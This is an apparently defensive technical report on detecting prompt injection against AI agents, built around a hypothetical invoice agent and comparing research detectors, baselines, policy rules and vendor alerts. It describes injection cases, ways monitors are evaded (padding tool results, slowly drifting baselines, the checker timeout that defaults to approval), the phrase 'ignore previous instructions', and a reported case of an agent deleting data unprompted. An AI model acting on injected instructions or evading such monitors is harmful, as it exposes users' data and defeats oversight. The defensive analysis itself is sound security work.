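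MELON compares only the recipients, so it also can't distinguish a normal confirmation from one with the salary data attached. Contoso would have to compare the body too, which would make the result more sensitive to harmless changes in wording.

The delay matters less for invoices than for a live chat, since a supplier won't notice another 20 seconds. Contoso could reduce the delay by checking only calls that search sensitive files, change records or send data out. Chennabasappa and colleagues are exploring a similar option, running a full check only when the stakes are high.

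### When the user tells the agent to follow a document

Suppose a Contoso accountant asks an agent to complete a shared month-end checklist. One item is to email the list of unpaid invoices to the finance director. An insider has added another item, which is to send the same list to an outside address that is supposedly the auditor's. The accountant wants the agent to follow the checklist, so a tool call is no longer suspicious just because it came from the document.

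| Method | Email to the finance director | Email to the false auditor | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | Probably allowed | Could go either way | The user asked for everything on the list, but the judge's prompt warns that tool results may be untrustworthy |
| AlignmentCheck | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | The judge can't see the checklist, and both emails look like month-end work |
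| MELON | Flagged | Flagged | The rerun follows both items without needing the accountant's request |
| AttriGuard | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | The request tells the agent to carry out whatever the rewritten checklist describes |

None of the four methods can reliably separate the genuine item from the planted one. He and colleagues say they don't try to. They think AttriGuard is right to attribute the call to the user, because the user gave control to the document, and that checking the document for tampering is a separate problem. Zhu and colleagues prefer to treat giving a document that control as a security risk. That is reasonable for a list on a public web page, but for an internal checklist it would mean stopping the agent every month.

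The useful difference between the two items is who wrote them, which Contoso could check in the document's edit history. It could also let only certain people change the checklist, or ask the accountant to approve any email to an outside address. If the edit history shows that the insider added the item without permission, the cause label fits, because the accountant authorised the company's checklist and not the insider's addition.

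A user can also let external content make only part of a decision. He et al. give the example of telling an agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The page may legitimately determine which of the two gets the email. If the agent emails Carol instead, the user's request doesn't explain the call, and AttriGuard should still be able to catch it.

Bill payments are harder to check because the most important argument in the tool call, the account number, comes from the bill itself. If an accountant tells the agent to pay a bill and a thief has changed the account number, the payment still matches the request. MELON would flag the altered bill, but it also flagged a legitimate one in its own tests. A better check is to compare the account number with the supplier's details on file.

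### Evidence for a cause label

An alert from one of these methods can contain much more than a score, but only some of it helps to establish the cause:

| Method | What the alert can include | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | The call, its score and a written reason for each user instruction; any off-task instruction in a tool result, with the tool that returned it | The call didn't serve the request, and a matching instruction may explain it |
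| AlignmentCheck | The call and the judge's written reasoning | The call didn't serve the request |
| MELON | The matching calls and the outside text in the rerun | The outside text could produce the call without the user's request |
| AttriGuard | The original call, the calls in the rerun, and the original and rewritten text | The call depended on how the outside text was worded |

A judge's verdict alone isn't enough to label the cause of a tool call, because an agent can do something unrelated to its task without reading anything hostile. In the Replit case, which involved no attacker, a judge might well have stopped the deletion, but its alert would have looked much like one for an injection. MELON would probably have raised no alert, because no outside text prompted the deletion. AttriGuard might have allowed the deletion if the agent made the same mistake in the rerun.

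An analyst also has to check the judge's explanation. In another example from Chennabasappa and colleagues, a user wanted some Halloween items, but a tool result contained a false request to list saved apartments instead, and the agent followed it. Six judge models all flagged the call, but the smallest model's explanation described a product search instead of the call it was supposed to judge. Copying that explanation into the incident record would mislead the investigation.

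Reruns provide better evidence because they show how the agent acts when its input changes. MELON can show that the outside text was enough to produce the call, and AttriGuard can show that the call disappeared when the commands were removed from that text. Both results together would give an investigator strong reason to suspect an injection. However, a single rerun can differ by chance, and AttriGuard's rewriting can remove a fact that a legitimate call needed. The alert should include the exact inputs, outputs and model version so that investigators can repeat the test when they reconstruct the attack.

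Reruns can also fail to identify the source of an injection. Both methods test the tool results together, so if the agent has read five documents, the alert doesn't show which one was hostile. Neither method alters the tool descriptions. If the injection is in a calendar tool's description, it will also influence AttriGuard's rerun, and the harmful call may pass the check. MELON might raise an alert, but the analyst would then search the documents, which don't contain the injection.

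## Checking a tool call against past behaviour and fixed rules

The checks in the previous section require the user's request. A detector can work without it by comparing the agent's calls with a baseline, which is a record of the agent's normal behaviour, or with a fixed list of the calls the agent may make. Neither method relies on recognising hostile text, so rewording an injection doesn't help an attacker if it leads to the same calls.

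### What a baseline records

Rozen recommends recording which tools an agent calls, in what order and with what range of arguments, along with the network destinations it contacts and the identities it uses. The size of outgoing requests is also worth recording. Contoso's baseline might compare with the invoice attack like this:

| Feature | Normal runs | The attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tool order | Update the record and send an email, sometimes after a knowledge search | Knowledge search, then an email |
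| Arguments | Searches about payment terms and refunds | A search for salary data |
| Destination | The address the invoice came from | The attacker's mailbox, which may be the same address |
| Data volume | Emails of about 3 KB | An email of 48 KB |
| Identity use | The agent's own account | The agent's own account |

Only the search terms and the size of the email clearly stand out.

A simple score for a quantity such as size is its distance from the average in standard deviations, *z* = (*x* − μ)/σ. If normal emails average 3 KB with a standard deviation of 1.5 KB, the 48 KB email scores 30. Adding a single stolen figure, such as one person's salary, to a normal email would barely change its score.

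To check the order of tool calls, a detector can estimate the probability *p* of each call given the one before it and use −log *p* as the score. Suppose that after updating a record, the agent sent an email in 990 of 1,000 runs and searched in the other ten. An email then scores 0.01 and a search 4.6. A call that never followed an update would score infinity, so detectors usually reserve a small probability for such calls. *ProbGuard* (2025) uses a model of this general kind, called a Markov chain, and estimates how far off its probabilities might be given the limited number of runs it learned from.

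Arguments and results are harder to score, but they contain most of the evidence. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained classifiers on both normal and attacked sessions. One classifier received only the tool names, the length of each response and a numeric code for the arguments. Given one attacked and one harmless session, it rated the attacked one as more likely to be attacked 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another classifier, which received only the meaning of the arguments and responses, did so about 92% of the time. Some of the difference may come from the classifier learning to recognise a model's style, because the attacked sessions all came from one model and the harmless ones from eight.

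*Agent-Sentry* (2026) also records where each argument's value came from. In its example, an email agent forwards a message and then deletes it, which is unusual and may mean an attacker is hiding a theft. Agent-Sentry blocks clearly bad calls and allows clearly good ones. It checks uncertain calls against a list of trusted values and then, if necessary, uses a model to check the user's intent. Because the baseline settles the clear cases, the model doesn't have to judge every call.

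### How TraceAegis learns from normal runs

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, describe a detector that learns its constraints from normal runs. One of their examples is a clinic agent that takes a patient's symptoms, asks a tool which departments to visit and fetches a checklist from each department. TraceAegis works as follows:

1. A gateway logs the input and output of each tool and the order of the calls. TraceAegis doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning.
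2. TraceAegis gives each tool a level, based on how early the tool appears across all the normal runs. Tools that appear in either order, such as the orthopaedics and psychiatry checklists, end up on the same level.
3. It splits each run into short units that contain one tool from each level. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort produces two units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry.
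4. A language model turns all the units with the same tools into one rule. For example, knee pain and arm pain become conditions for a visit to orthopaedics.
5. TraceAegis splits a new run in the same way. It raises an alert if any unit is unfamiliar. If all are familiar, a language model checks the conditions, so foot pain followed by the ear, nose and throat checklist would raise an alert.

Without the splitting, one model's F1 on the clinic data fell from 0.948 to 0.499. In one example, the model merged gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology visits into a single muddled rule.

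Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on simulated clinic and procurement agents. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs had an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and the rest had a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The table gives results for a strong and a weak language model.

| Agent and model | Unfamiliar sequences caught | Wrong content caught | False-alarm rate |
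|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 142 of 150 | 149 of 150 | About 8% |
| Clinic, Gemma 3 27B | 143 of 150 | 137 of 150 | About 36% |
| Procurement, GPT-OSS-120B | 150 of 150 | 130 of 150 | About 6% |
| Procurement, Gemma 3 27B | 150 of 150 | 64 of 150 | About 22% |

The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published scores, assuming that half of the test runs were abnormal. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) gives that share for this test. Even an 8% rate would burden analysts. If an agent made 1,000 runs a day and attackers hijacked 20 of them, the analysts would get about 75 false alarms along with 19 real detections.

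In the procurement tests, order was much easier to check than content. The agent follows a fixed tree of departments, so TraceAegis caught every unfamiliar sequence, whichever model it used. But it missed between 20 and 86 of the 150 runs in which the agent followed a familiar sequence for the wrong item, such as sending an audit service through the equipment division.

A technology company's internal attack team also tested TraceAegis on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one attack, a hidden payload in a public repository made the agent write its report before it finished verifying its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 planted changes to the sequence of the agent's steps or its conditions. The method suits this agent well because the agent works through five stages in a fixed order. Contoso's orchestrator plans each run freely, so more of its legitimate runs would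 contain something new.

### Writing a rule for each call

A company that knows what its agent is for can write down the permitted calls instead of learning them. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, provide a language for such rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions on its arguments. A simplified set for the invoice agent might be:

```
allow  search_knowledge  when topic in ["payment terms", "refunds"]
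allow  update_record     when table == "suppliers"
allow  send_email        when to in ["billing@supplier-a.example",
                                     "accounts@supplier-b.example"]
forbid send_email        when attachments.length > 0
```

Progent applies the forbid rules first, then looks for a rule that allows the call, and blocks the call if it finds none. When the hostile invoice leads the agent to search for the topic "salaries", the search fails the first rule's condition, so Progent blocks it by default. It would also block an email to any address that isn't on the list, including a new supplier's.

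The rule works because the tool has a separate field for the topic. If the tool took free text, the rule would have to match words in the query, and a search for "payment terms and salaries" might pass.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance from staff at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They say the most critical design pattern for securing agents is to block each tool call when it is made unless a rule allows it, and they suggest two rule engines, Cedar and Open Policy Agent. The check should run where the agent can't change it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes a service that runs the check at a gateway, outside the agent's code, and logs every decision.

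Fixed rules suit the invoice agent because every run has the same purpose. A general assistant needs different rules for each task, so Progent can have a language model write them from the user's request and revise them as tool results arrive. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, then determines whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't. Progent applies narrower rules automatically but requires approval for wider ones, so although an injection might lead the model to propose a wider rule, it wouldn't take effect without approval.

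With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues had the system approve every wider rule automatically in that test, so the result doesn't depend on a careful reviewer. When a person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

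Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the permissions of the user's task, such as steering a shopping agent towards the attacker's product. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out in its review of Progent that hand-written rules can also be wrong.

Rules that examine one call at a time can also miss attacks that combine individually harmless calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites attacks of this kind that succeed more than 90% of the time. Contoso could add a rule that blocks outside email once the agent has opened a confidential file. The rule engine would then need a record of earlier calls and of which file each result came from.

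### What a denied call reveals

If the rules allow everything a task needs, an agent doing its job should rarely break one. A denial is therefore a useful alert, and the log can include the tool, its arguments and the condition that failed. Contoso's analysts would want to know that an invoice agent tried to search for salaries, even though the search never ran.

The denial doesn't show why the agent attempted the call. In the main example in Shi and colleagues' paper, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. Alice wants a summary of recent emails posted to Slack, but the initial rules don't allow the agent to read those emails or post. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the company refused every request for wider rules, it could log denials for both the Slack post and the forwarding. Both instructions arrived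 by email, but the user had authorised only the Slack post.

A denial can also result from a model's mistake, a user who asks for too much, or a developer who added a tool without adding a rule. After a denial, Progent's default message tells the agent to try other tools or arguments, so one injection could produce several denials followed by a call that succeeds. The team should group denials from the same run and check what the agent did next.

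### Setting up a baseline and keeping it current

The AWS and SANS guidance advises collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning detection rules, starting with the agents that pose the highest risk. Rozen reports that most products learn for days or weeks and raise no alerts during that time. An hour would be too short, because the agent would soon receive an ordinary request for the first time, which might trigger a false alert.

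Thirty days of history is a sensible minimum for a baseline, but it won't capture everything. An agent that processes 100 invoices a day, one per run, would complete 3,000 runs in that time. If one run in 5,000 involves some legitimate but unusual request, there is a 55% chance that the baseline will contain no examples of it. A baseline built in spring will also contain no year-end work.

A company with several similar agents can build a baseline for each agent or share one among all agents in the same role. Rozen prefers separate baselines because behaviour that is normal for one agent can be suspicious for another. A shared baseline accumulates data faster and gives a new agent something to start from, but it hides differences between agents. If Contoso pooled the baselines of its French and German invoice agents, an email from the German agent to a French supplier would look normal. Contoso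 could instead share the record of tool order and keep a separate record of destinations for each agent.

A baseline from another organisation is probably not much use. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on one set of simulated agent runs and tested them on AgentDojo. None did better than chance at ranking attacked runs above harmless ones. AlignmentCheck, Meta's judge that compares calls with the user's goal, ranked attacked runs above harmless ones 93% of the time without training on either set.

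New releases that add tools can cause false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all tool names from detectors that had learned to rely on them, one detector's false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%, and another's from 4.5% to 74%. Hiding some of the names during training largely prevented the rise for the second detector. Before a release, Contoso could run the new version on recorded invoices in a test environment, add the new calls to the baseline and recheck the alert threshold. Fixed rules can protect the agent while the new baseline is being built.

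### Where baselines fail

An unusual tool call often comes from a rare but legitimate request. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs and 39% of harmless runs that were meant to be hard to classify. If 2% of runs were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every real one. Abbasi and colleagues trained these detectors on both attacks and normal runs, so a baseline built only from normal runs could do better or worse.

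Many baselines update continuously, so an attacker who changes the agent's behaviour gradually can also change what counts as normal. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) reports that, as an agent's choice of tools slowly shifted, the anomaly score peaked at 0.388 at step 261 and then fell to 0.270 by step 299, because the baseline had adapted to the drift. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes the same problem in network monitoring. A team could keep an unchanging copy of the baseline from the last approved release and compare the agent with both versions.

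If the hostile invoice arrives in the first month, during the learning period, the salary search becomes part of Contoso's normal record. TraceAegis is particularly exposed because its design lets new data add relationships between tools but never remove old ones. A team can reduce the risk by reading the rarest sequences before accepting the baseline and scanning the text that led to them for injections.

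*Injected calls within the normal range.* Zavrak's classifier caught 87% of attacks that changed both the arguments and the results of tools, but only 37% of those that changed the arguments alone. Zavrak suggests that swapping one file path or document number for another may look like normal variation. At Contoso, if the agent answered a request for the largest acceptable early-payment discount by writing to the invoice's own return address, its call could match the baseline on every feature.

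Attacks that leave most of a run unchanged are also hard to detect. *AgentDrift* (2026) used a deliberately crude detector that counted features such as outside web addresses and suspicious words. It flagged 88% of full hijacks but only 8.2% of partial ones, a lower rate than for harmless runs (10.5%).

An attacker can control some of the features a detector uses. Several of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors relied heavily on the length of tool results. Adding 1,200 characters to each injected result cut one detector's detection rate from 77% to 3% and another's from 68% to zero. The researchers edited recorded runs, so they didn't test whether the longer injections would still fool the agent.

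### Which labels the alerts support

| Alert on its own | Actor label | Cause label |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual activity in an account's log | Suspected | Unknown |
| Unusual call in the agent's own record | Yes | Unknown |
| Denied call at a gateway that can identify the agent | Yes, for the attempt | Unknown |

Unusual activity by an account is the weakest of these because a thief using the agent's credential would probably depart from the baseline too.

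None of the alerts is enough to label the cause. TraceAegis treats a run as abnormal whether the user asked for something outside the agent's purpose, a tool returned a wrong answer by accident, or an attacker planted an instruction in the tool's response. The alerts could look identical in all three cases. Contoso could change the cause field to "suspected" if a text scanner had also flagged the invoice in the same run, or if the agent no longer made the call when it repeated the step with the invoice's commands rewritten.

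## What current runtime tools report

If a commercial runtime tool is monitoring Contoso's agent when the hostile invoice arrives, the alert might identify the agent, identify a prompt injection, or report only a blocked action, depending on the product. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, CrowdStrike and Elastic all document alerts or detection rules for AI agents, but none explains how its product would establish that a particular text led to a particular call.

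Vendors' documents describe what a product is supposed to do but give little evidence of how often it succeeds. Many of the features are also in preview, meaning the vendor has released them early and may still change them. Some alert names and severities have lasted only a few months.

### Checks before a Copilot Studio agent uses a tool

Contoso's invoice agent runs on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building agents with little or no code. Before an agent built there uses a tool, it can send details of the planned call to a security product, either Microsoft Defender or another vendor's, which returns "allow" or "block". Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real-Time Security Controls for AI Agents* (2025) reported the feature that September, and Microsoft's set-up guide still had a preview notice in February 2026.

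Microsoft publishes the format of this exchange, so a buyer can see what any checker has to work with. A request can include:

- the user's message, the recent chat history and the agent's reason for choosing the tool
- recent results from other tools
- the tool's name, description and arguments
- identifiers for the agent, user, trigger, conversation and step in the plan

That covers most of the fields a detector needs, but several are optional, including the chat history and the earlier tool results. An indirect injection would often be in those results.

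In Microsoft's example, a user asks the agent to email a customer. The agent fills in the right address but adds a hacker's address to the BCC field. The checker blocks the call and reports that the BCC field contains a noncompliant address. Its response has fields for a yes-or-no decision, a reason code, an explanation and free-form diagnostics, but no standard field for the cause. One vendor could write "prompt injection" in the explanation, while another could describe the same attack as a policy violation.

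The format also has two gaps that matter for an agent like Contoso's. First, it describes a trigger only by an ID and a type name. Microsoft says the request includes context from the triggering email, so the email's text presumably arrives in another field, such as the user's message, where a checker could mistake it for an instruction from Contoso. Second, the request describes only the tool the agent is about to use. If the injection is in a calendar tool's description and the agent calls the email tool, the checker won't receive the injected text.

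Copilot Studio waits one second for a checker's reply. If none arrives, the agent assumes approval and makes the call, according to Microsoft's announcement of the feature. This keeps agents working when a checker breaks, but a network fault or an overloaded server can let calls through unchecked. One second is also short for some of the stronger detection methods. AlignmentCheck's judge took longer than that to flag the website in the recorded run, and AttriGuard's extra rerun would probably take too long as well.

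A team should therefore look for calls that went ahead without an answer from the checker. Copilot Studio logs each exchange with the checker, according to Visual Studio Magazine. Miller (2025), in *Defender for Cloud Apps Helps Protect Copilot Studio Agents*, writes that turning on Defender's check also sends a record of every outgoing tool call to Purview, Microsoft's compliance product. Comparing the two records might show how often the checker was too slow.

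Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* says that when Defender blocks a call, it notifies the user and puts an "informative" alert in its portal. The guide doesn't give the alert's exact name. If the customer hasn't connected Defender to Microsoft 365, Defender still blocks the call but raises no alert, according to the guide. Contoso's agent has no user to notify, so without that connection the block might appear only in Copilot Studio's activity history.

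Defender's block can come before or after the agent reads sensitive data. In Microsoft's invoice scenario, Defender stops the knowledge search, before the agent reads anything sensitive. In the shared-document scenario, it stops only the outgoing email, after the agent has read the confidential file. Microsoft also describes an attacker who questions a public support chatbot to find out which tools and data it can reach. Defender detects the probing and blocks the resulting tool calls. Here the attacker types directly to the chatbot, so an analyst who assumed that every block meant an indirect injection would search for planted text that doesn't exist.

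The security company CrowdStrike sells a competing check for the same agents. According to its announcement, *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* (30 July 2026), the product compares the tool's name and arguments with the customer's policy and replies within Copilot Studio's time limit. A block, like a denial from Progent, means that the call broke a rule. CrowdStrike records each check on a Findings page, but the announcement gives no alert names or severities.

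### When a blocked call produces no alert

Microsoft also checks tool calls that pass through the gateway of Agent 365, its system for managing a company's agents. Microsoft (2026) announced the preview of this check on 30 April. In June, Microsoft still described blocked actions there as alerts. Since 1 July 2026, according to Microsoft's transition guide, real-time rules have instead recorded "behaviors", which are entries in a searchable table called BehaviorInfo.

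An entry in that table reaches an analyst only if somebody searches for it or writes a detection rule that turns certain entries into alerts. Rules that customers had set to block also stopped blocking on 1 July, and customers had to recreate them under a new settings page. A company that missed the notice of the change would have lost both blocking and alerts that day. Microsoft kept a separate set of alerts that arrive shortly after the event.

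Trent explains in a guide to setting up the new rules that the default rule only records suspicious calls. To block these calls, customers add their own rules, choosing from detection types such as leaked secrets or contact with untrusted domains. The rules cover Work IQ (Microsoft's set of MCP servers for Microsoft 365 data) and any other MCP servers the customer has registered. They don't protect an agent that uses unsupported tools.

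The entries record a title, a description, attack techniques and the account involved. The agent's identifier and the tool's arguments are in a different table, and Trent provides a query that joins the two by account alone. If an account made 200 tool calls in a week, the query would pair each suspicious entry with all 200, and an analyst would have to compare times to find the right one.

The status of the Copilot Studio check is less clear. Microsoft's transition guide lists real-time protection for Copilot Studio agents among the features that require an Agent 365 licence from 1 July, but it also says that the version offered through Defender for Cloud Apps is unchanged and that its users don't need to do anything. A customer using that version should confirm that it still blocks calls and raises alerts.

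### Hooks in coding agents

Defender for Endpoint, which protects individual computers, monitors coding agents through their hooks. The June 2026 preview supported Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, and only on Windows machines that received beta updates. Microsoft's *defender news* announced general availability on Windows at the Ignite conference of 17–20 November 2026. By then, Defender also supported OpenClaw and the chat function of ChatGPT's desktop app.

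Defender scans the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each tool's response. Microsoft gives the example of a coding agent that fetches a project's documentation to answer a question. The page contains hidden instructions to read a local file of secrets and post its contents to an outside address. Defender finds the injection in the tool's response and blocks the action before any data leaves the computer. It then raises an alert named "Suspicious AI prompt injection".

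Of the alert names in Microsoft's documentation, this one comes closest to a cause label. In the example, however, Defender detected the hostile text before the agent made the harmful call. Microsoft writes that the agent was about to comply, but the alert alone can't establish that, because agents often ignore injections. An alert triggered by the agent trying to upload the file would have the same name but would be much stronger evidence that the agent had followed the text.

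An analyst needs to know which scan raised the alert. Microsoft lists the alert's main details as the detection type, severity, affected agent and process tree (the chain of programs that started one another), along with recommended actions. The November release adds details of the agent's session. A buyer should trigger an alert and check whether it shows which scan raised it, the hostile text and where that text came from.

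CrowdStrike also uses Claude Code's hooks. The company said in July 2026 that its product can stop a dangerous tool call or a prompt containing a secret, and can link each event to a Claude Code session and user. Customers install it by adding a block of text to Claude Code's settings file. Coding agents can often edit files, so a customer would want to know what prevents an injected command from removing that block. Microsoft says its own setting is protected against unauthorised changes.

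By November 2026, CrowdStrike was selling these features as part of a larger product. CrowdStrike says *Falcon Guardian* detects direct and indirect injections and connects users' prompts with the programs and system actions that follow. With this, CrowdStrike comes closer than the other four vendors to offering the evidence for a cause label. However, it doesn't explain on the product page how Falcon Guardian would distinguish an injected action from a mistake. CrowdStrike has also announced a gateway for AI traffic, which it described as "coming soon".

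### Alerts that name the agent

Google's Security Command Center, which collects security alerts for Google Cloud customers, includes an alert called "Discovery: AI Agent Unauthorized Service Account API Call". According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview*, it reports an unauthorised call that a service account made to an outside project through an AI agent. The detector uses audit logs of administrative activity and was still in preview in May 2026.

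The alert labels the actor but not the cause, because the audit log doesn't include what the agent had read. Google suggests that an unauthorised person may be trying to use the agent to learn about resources or switch services on and off. The same log entry could result from an injection, a user who asked for too much, or a developer who configured the wrong project.

"Unauthorized" in the alert's name probably means that access control did not permit the call. If Contoso ran its agent on Google's cloud, the attack wouldn't trigger this alert, because the agent has permission to search the knowledge base and send email. Google also has detectors that check the effect of a call. One reports when an agent copies data from BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, to a place outside the organisation, which could catch an injected call even if the agent had every permission it needed. Other detectors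 monitor the programs running alongside the agent for signs such as malicious scripts or searches for passwords, and could catch an attack like the one on Cline.

None of the detectors on this list checks prompts or tool results for injections. Google documents some general AI detectors separately, so a customer should ask whether any of those does, and whether its alerts share an identifier with the alerts about agents' actions. The service that monitors running programs can take up to a minute to start, so it may miss the beginning of a run. It also keeps no data about activity that it doesn't classify as an incident, so a team investigating another product's alert an hour later can't use it to find out what happened earlier.

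Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists a similar alert, "Anomalous tool invocation", for when an AI application connected to an Azure OpenAI model tries to use a tool in an unexpected way. Microsoft says this may indicate misuse or an attempted attack through the tool. Like any alert that compares activity with normal behaviour, it does not identify the cause.

Microsoft's claims about agents built on Foundry, its platform for software developers, are harder to match with specific alerts. *Extending Defender's AI Threat Protection to Microsoft Foundry Agents* (danielavillarreal, 2026) announced a public preview that started on 2 February and listed tool misuse among the risks it covers. Microsoft's alert list from the same month had twelve alerts for these agents, covering threats such as jailbreaks, malicious links and suspicious network addresses, but none was specifically for tool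 misuse. Microsoft planned to replace the agent alerts in July with equivalents drawn from Agent 365's records. A buyer who needs to detect tool misuse should ask which current alert reports it.

Elastic, which makes software for searching logs, publishes rules for AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents. One of them, reproduced on detection.fyi, a site that collects such rules, flags a burst of failed tool calls at a single gateway. This could expose an attacker who is testing what a tool will accept. But the logs identify only the gateway, not the caller or tool, so the rule can't support even an actor label. A tool that is broken for everyone produces the same burst, and Elastic advises checking for that before treating the failures as an attack. The rule would miss Contoso's attack because both injected calls succeed.

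### Alerts that name the injection

Amazon GuardDuty reports prompt injection as `Impact:IAMUser/PromptInjection.Direct`. The alert is part of AI Protection, an optional GuardDuty feature that was in preview in mid-July 2026, according to Classmethod's *[Update] GuardDuty AI Protection, which enables threat detection for AI-related services* (2026).

GuardDuty relies on Bedrock Guardrails to detect prompt injection. These are filters that customers can apply to the text going into and out of a model. The customer has to create a guardrail that includes a prompt-attack filter, and if an application calls the model without it, GuardDuty can't report the injection. AWS therefore recommends enforcing the guardrail across a whole account or organisation, so that protection doesn't depend on each application's developer.

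The alert shows the account or role that called the model, the guardrail and its version, whether the filter examined the model's input or output, and whether it blocked the text. It doesn't include a tool name, arguments or result, so the "Impact" in its name is misleading.

None of GuardDuty's AI alerts specifically covers injection through tool results. The 31 October 2026 version of AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection* lists only alerts for direct injection, unusual model calls and unusually high token use. Those alerts use records from AgentCore as well as Bedrock, but AWS doesn't describe any AgentCore alert for an injected tool call.

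Suppose Contoso ran its agent on Amazon's cloud and its software copied each invoice email into the prompt. The guardrail might still detect instructions that an attacker had hidden in an email. GuardDuty would then report a direct injection, even though the instructions came from the email, and name the agent's own role as the source. Contoso's analysts could then spend hours checking that role's credentials while the attacker's email stayed in the mailbox.

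GuardDuty can also report some consequences of an injection, though its alerts for them have generic names. Its Lambda Protection feature reports suspicious network activity related to Bedrock agents, such as contact with an attacker's server. AWS says a supply-chain attack or "complex prompting" could cause this, so the team has to find out which. Other GuardDuty alerts fire when someone removes a guardrail or turns off the logging of model calls. A team should investigate those promptly, because the injection alert stops working without the guardrail.

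Some of Microsoft's alerts distinguish more clearly between direct and indirect injection. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, Microsoft has separate alerts for an injection typed by a user and one in an infected SharePoint file, so the team can tell whether to question a user or clean up a file. But Defender raises these alerts when the attempt comes from a risky user, network address or session, so an ordinary employee who opens a poisoned file at the office might not trigger one. The February 2026 list for Foundry agents also includes an alert for ASCII smuggling, in which an attacker writes instructions in invisible characters, a technique Microsoft associates with indirect injection.

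Elastic's main rule for suspicious prompts is called "AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Targeting Credentials or Instance Metadata" and dates from 1 October 2026. It flags prompts that mention secret keys or the internal address from which cloud servers fetch their credentials. It also flags common injection phrases, such as a request to ignore previous instructions, when they appear with an attempt to obtain secrets or send data out. The rule searches only the caller's prompt, so it would miss an instruction on a web page that the agent fetched later. It raises an alert even when the model refuses the request.

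Elastic tags this rule with the ATLAS techniques AML.T0054 and AML.T0098, while AWS tags GuardDuty's alert with AML.T0051, the entry for prompt injection. The same sentence could trigger both products and be labeled with different technique IDs. A team counting injections by searching for AML.T0051 would miss all alerts from this Elastic rule.

### Severity and how far the attack got

Analysts usually start with the most severe alerts, but these products' severity levels are often a poor guide to whether an attack succeeded. Defender for Endpoint is the clearest example. If a customer sets it to block injections, it rates each alert from Low to Critical by assessed risk, so even a Critical alert describes an action that never happened. If the customer sets it to audit mode, which lets actions continue, it rates every alert Informational. Microsoft intends this to let teams review what Defender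 would have blocked without treating each alert as an active threat, but the attack may have gone ahead and data could have been stolen.

Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode and reviewing alerts for one to two weeks. During that time a team should read the Informational alerts first, or at least those where the agent later sent something out.

GuardDuty rates its direct-injection alert Low by default, and its documentation lists no exception for attacks that a guardrail detected but was not set to block. Microsoft's February list rates ASCII smuggling High and an attempted jailbreak of a Foundry agent Medium, even if a filter blocked the attempt. It rates "Anomalous tool invocation" Low, although this is the only one of the three events in which the AI has attempted an action.

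Google bases its severity levels more on the action. It rates an unauthorised API call Low, repeated permission failures Medium and copying BigQuery data to an outside table High. This works for most intrusions, but it can make injected calls harder to detect. If an agent looks up its own account's permissions, Google rates the event High when access control refuses the request and Low when access control allows it. An injected call usually has valid permission, so it would get the lower rating.

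A company that ignored all alerts rated below Medium would therefore miss most of those about tool calls. It could instead give higher priority to any session with both an alert about hostile text and an alert about an unusual call. This requires a common session identifier, which the Defender for Endpoint alert now includes but GuardDuty's documented fields do not.

### Evidence that the alerts are accurate

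CrowdStrike claims that Falcon Guardian detects 99% of prompt attacks within 100 milliseconds. According to a note on the product page, both numbers come from internal benchmark testing. CrowdStrike doesn't say there which attacks it used or how often the product flagged harmless text. The 99% figure also covers only prompt attacks, so it doesn't show how many injected tool calls the product would catch. In Liu's comparison of public classifiers, some did well on one set of attacks and failed on another, which is a reason for caution about CrowdStrike's figure.

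In their documentation for these alerts, Microsoft, Google and AWS give no detection or false-alarm rates and cite no independent tests. Elastic labels its prompt rules as low-noise, but this is its own rating. Miller's report, which comes from outside Microsoft, explains how the Copilot Studio check works but does not measure how many attacks it stops.

Jun Suzuki, an engineer at the Japanese technology company Classmethod, tested GuardDuty's new feature. He set up a guardrail and sent a model one of the best-known attack prompts, a request to ignore all earlier instructions and reveal its hidden ones. About ten minutes later, GuardDuty had produced two alerts, both rated Low severity (2.0). One correctly reported a direct injection. The other reported unusual use of the model, because Suzuki had sent several test prompts from a profile that GuardDuty hadn't seen before.

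The trial shows that the feature can work and that the alert contains the fields AWS describes. It doesn't measure accuracy, because Suzuki didn't test a range of attacks or harmless prompts, and it involved no agent or tool call. An analyst who saw only the second alert might have started by looking for a stolen credential.

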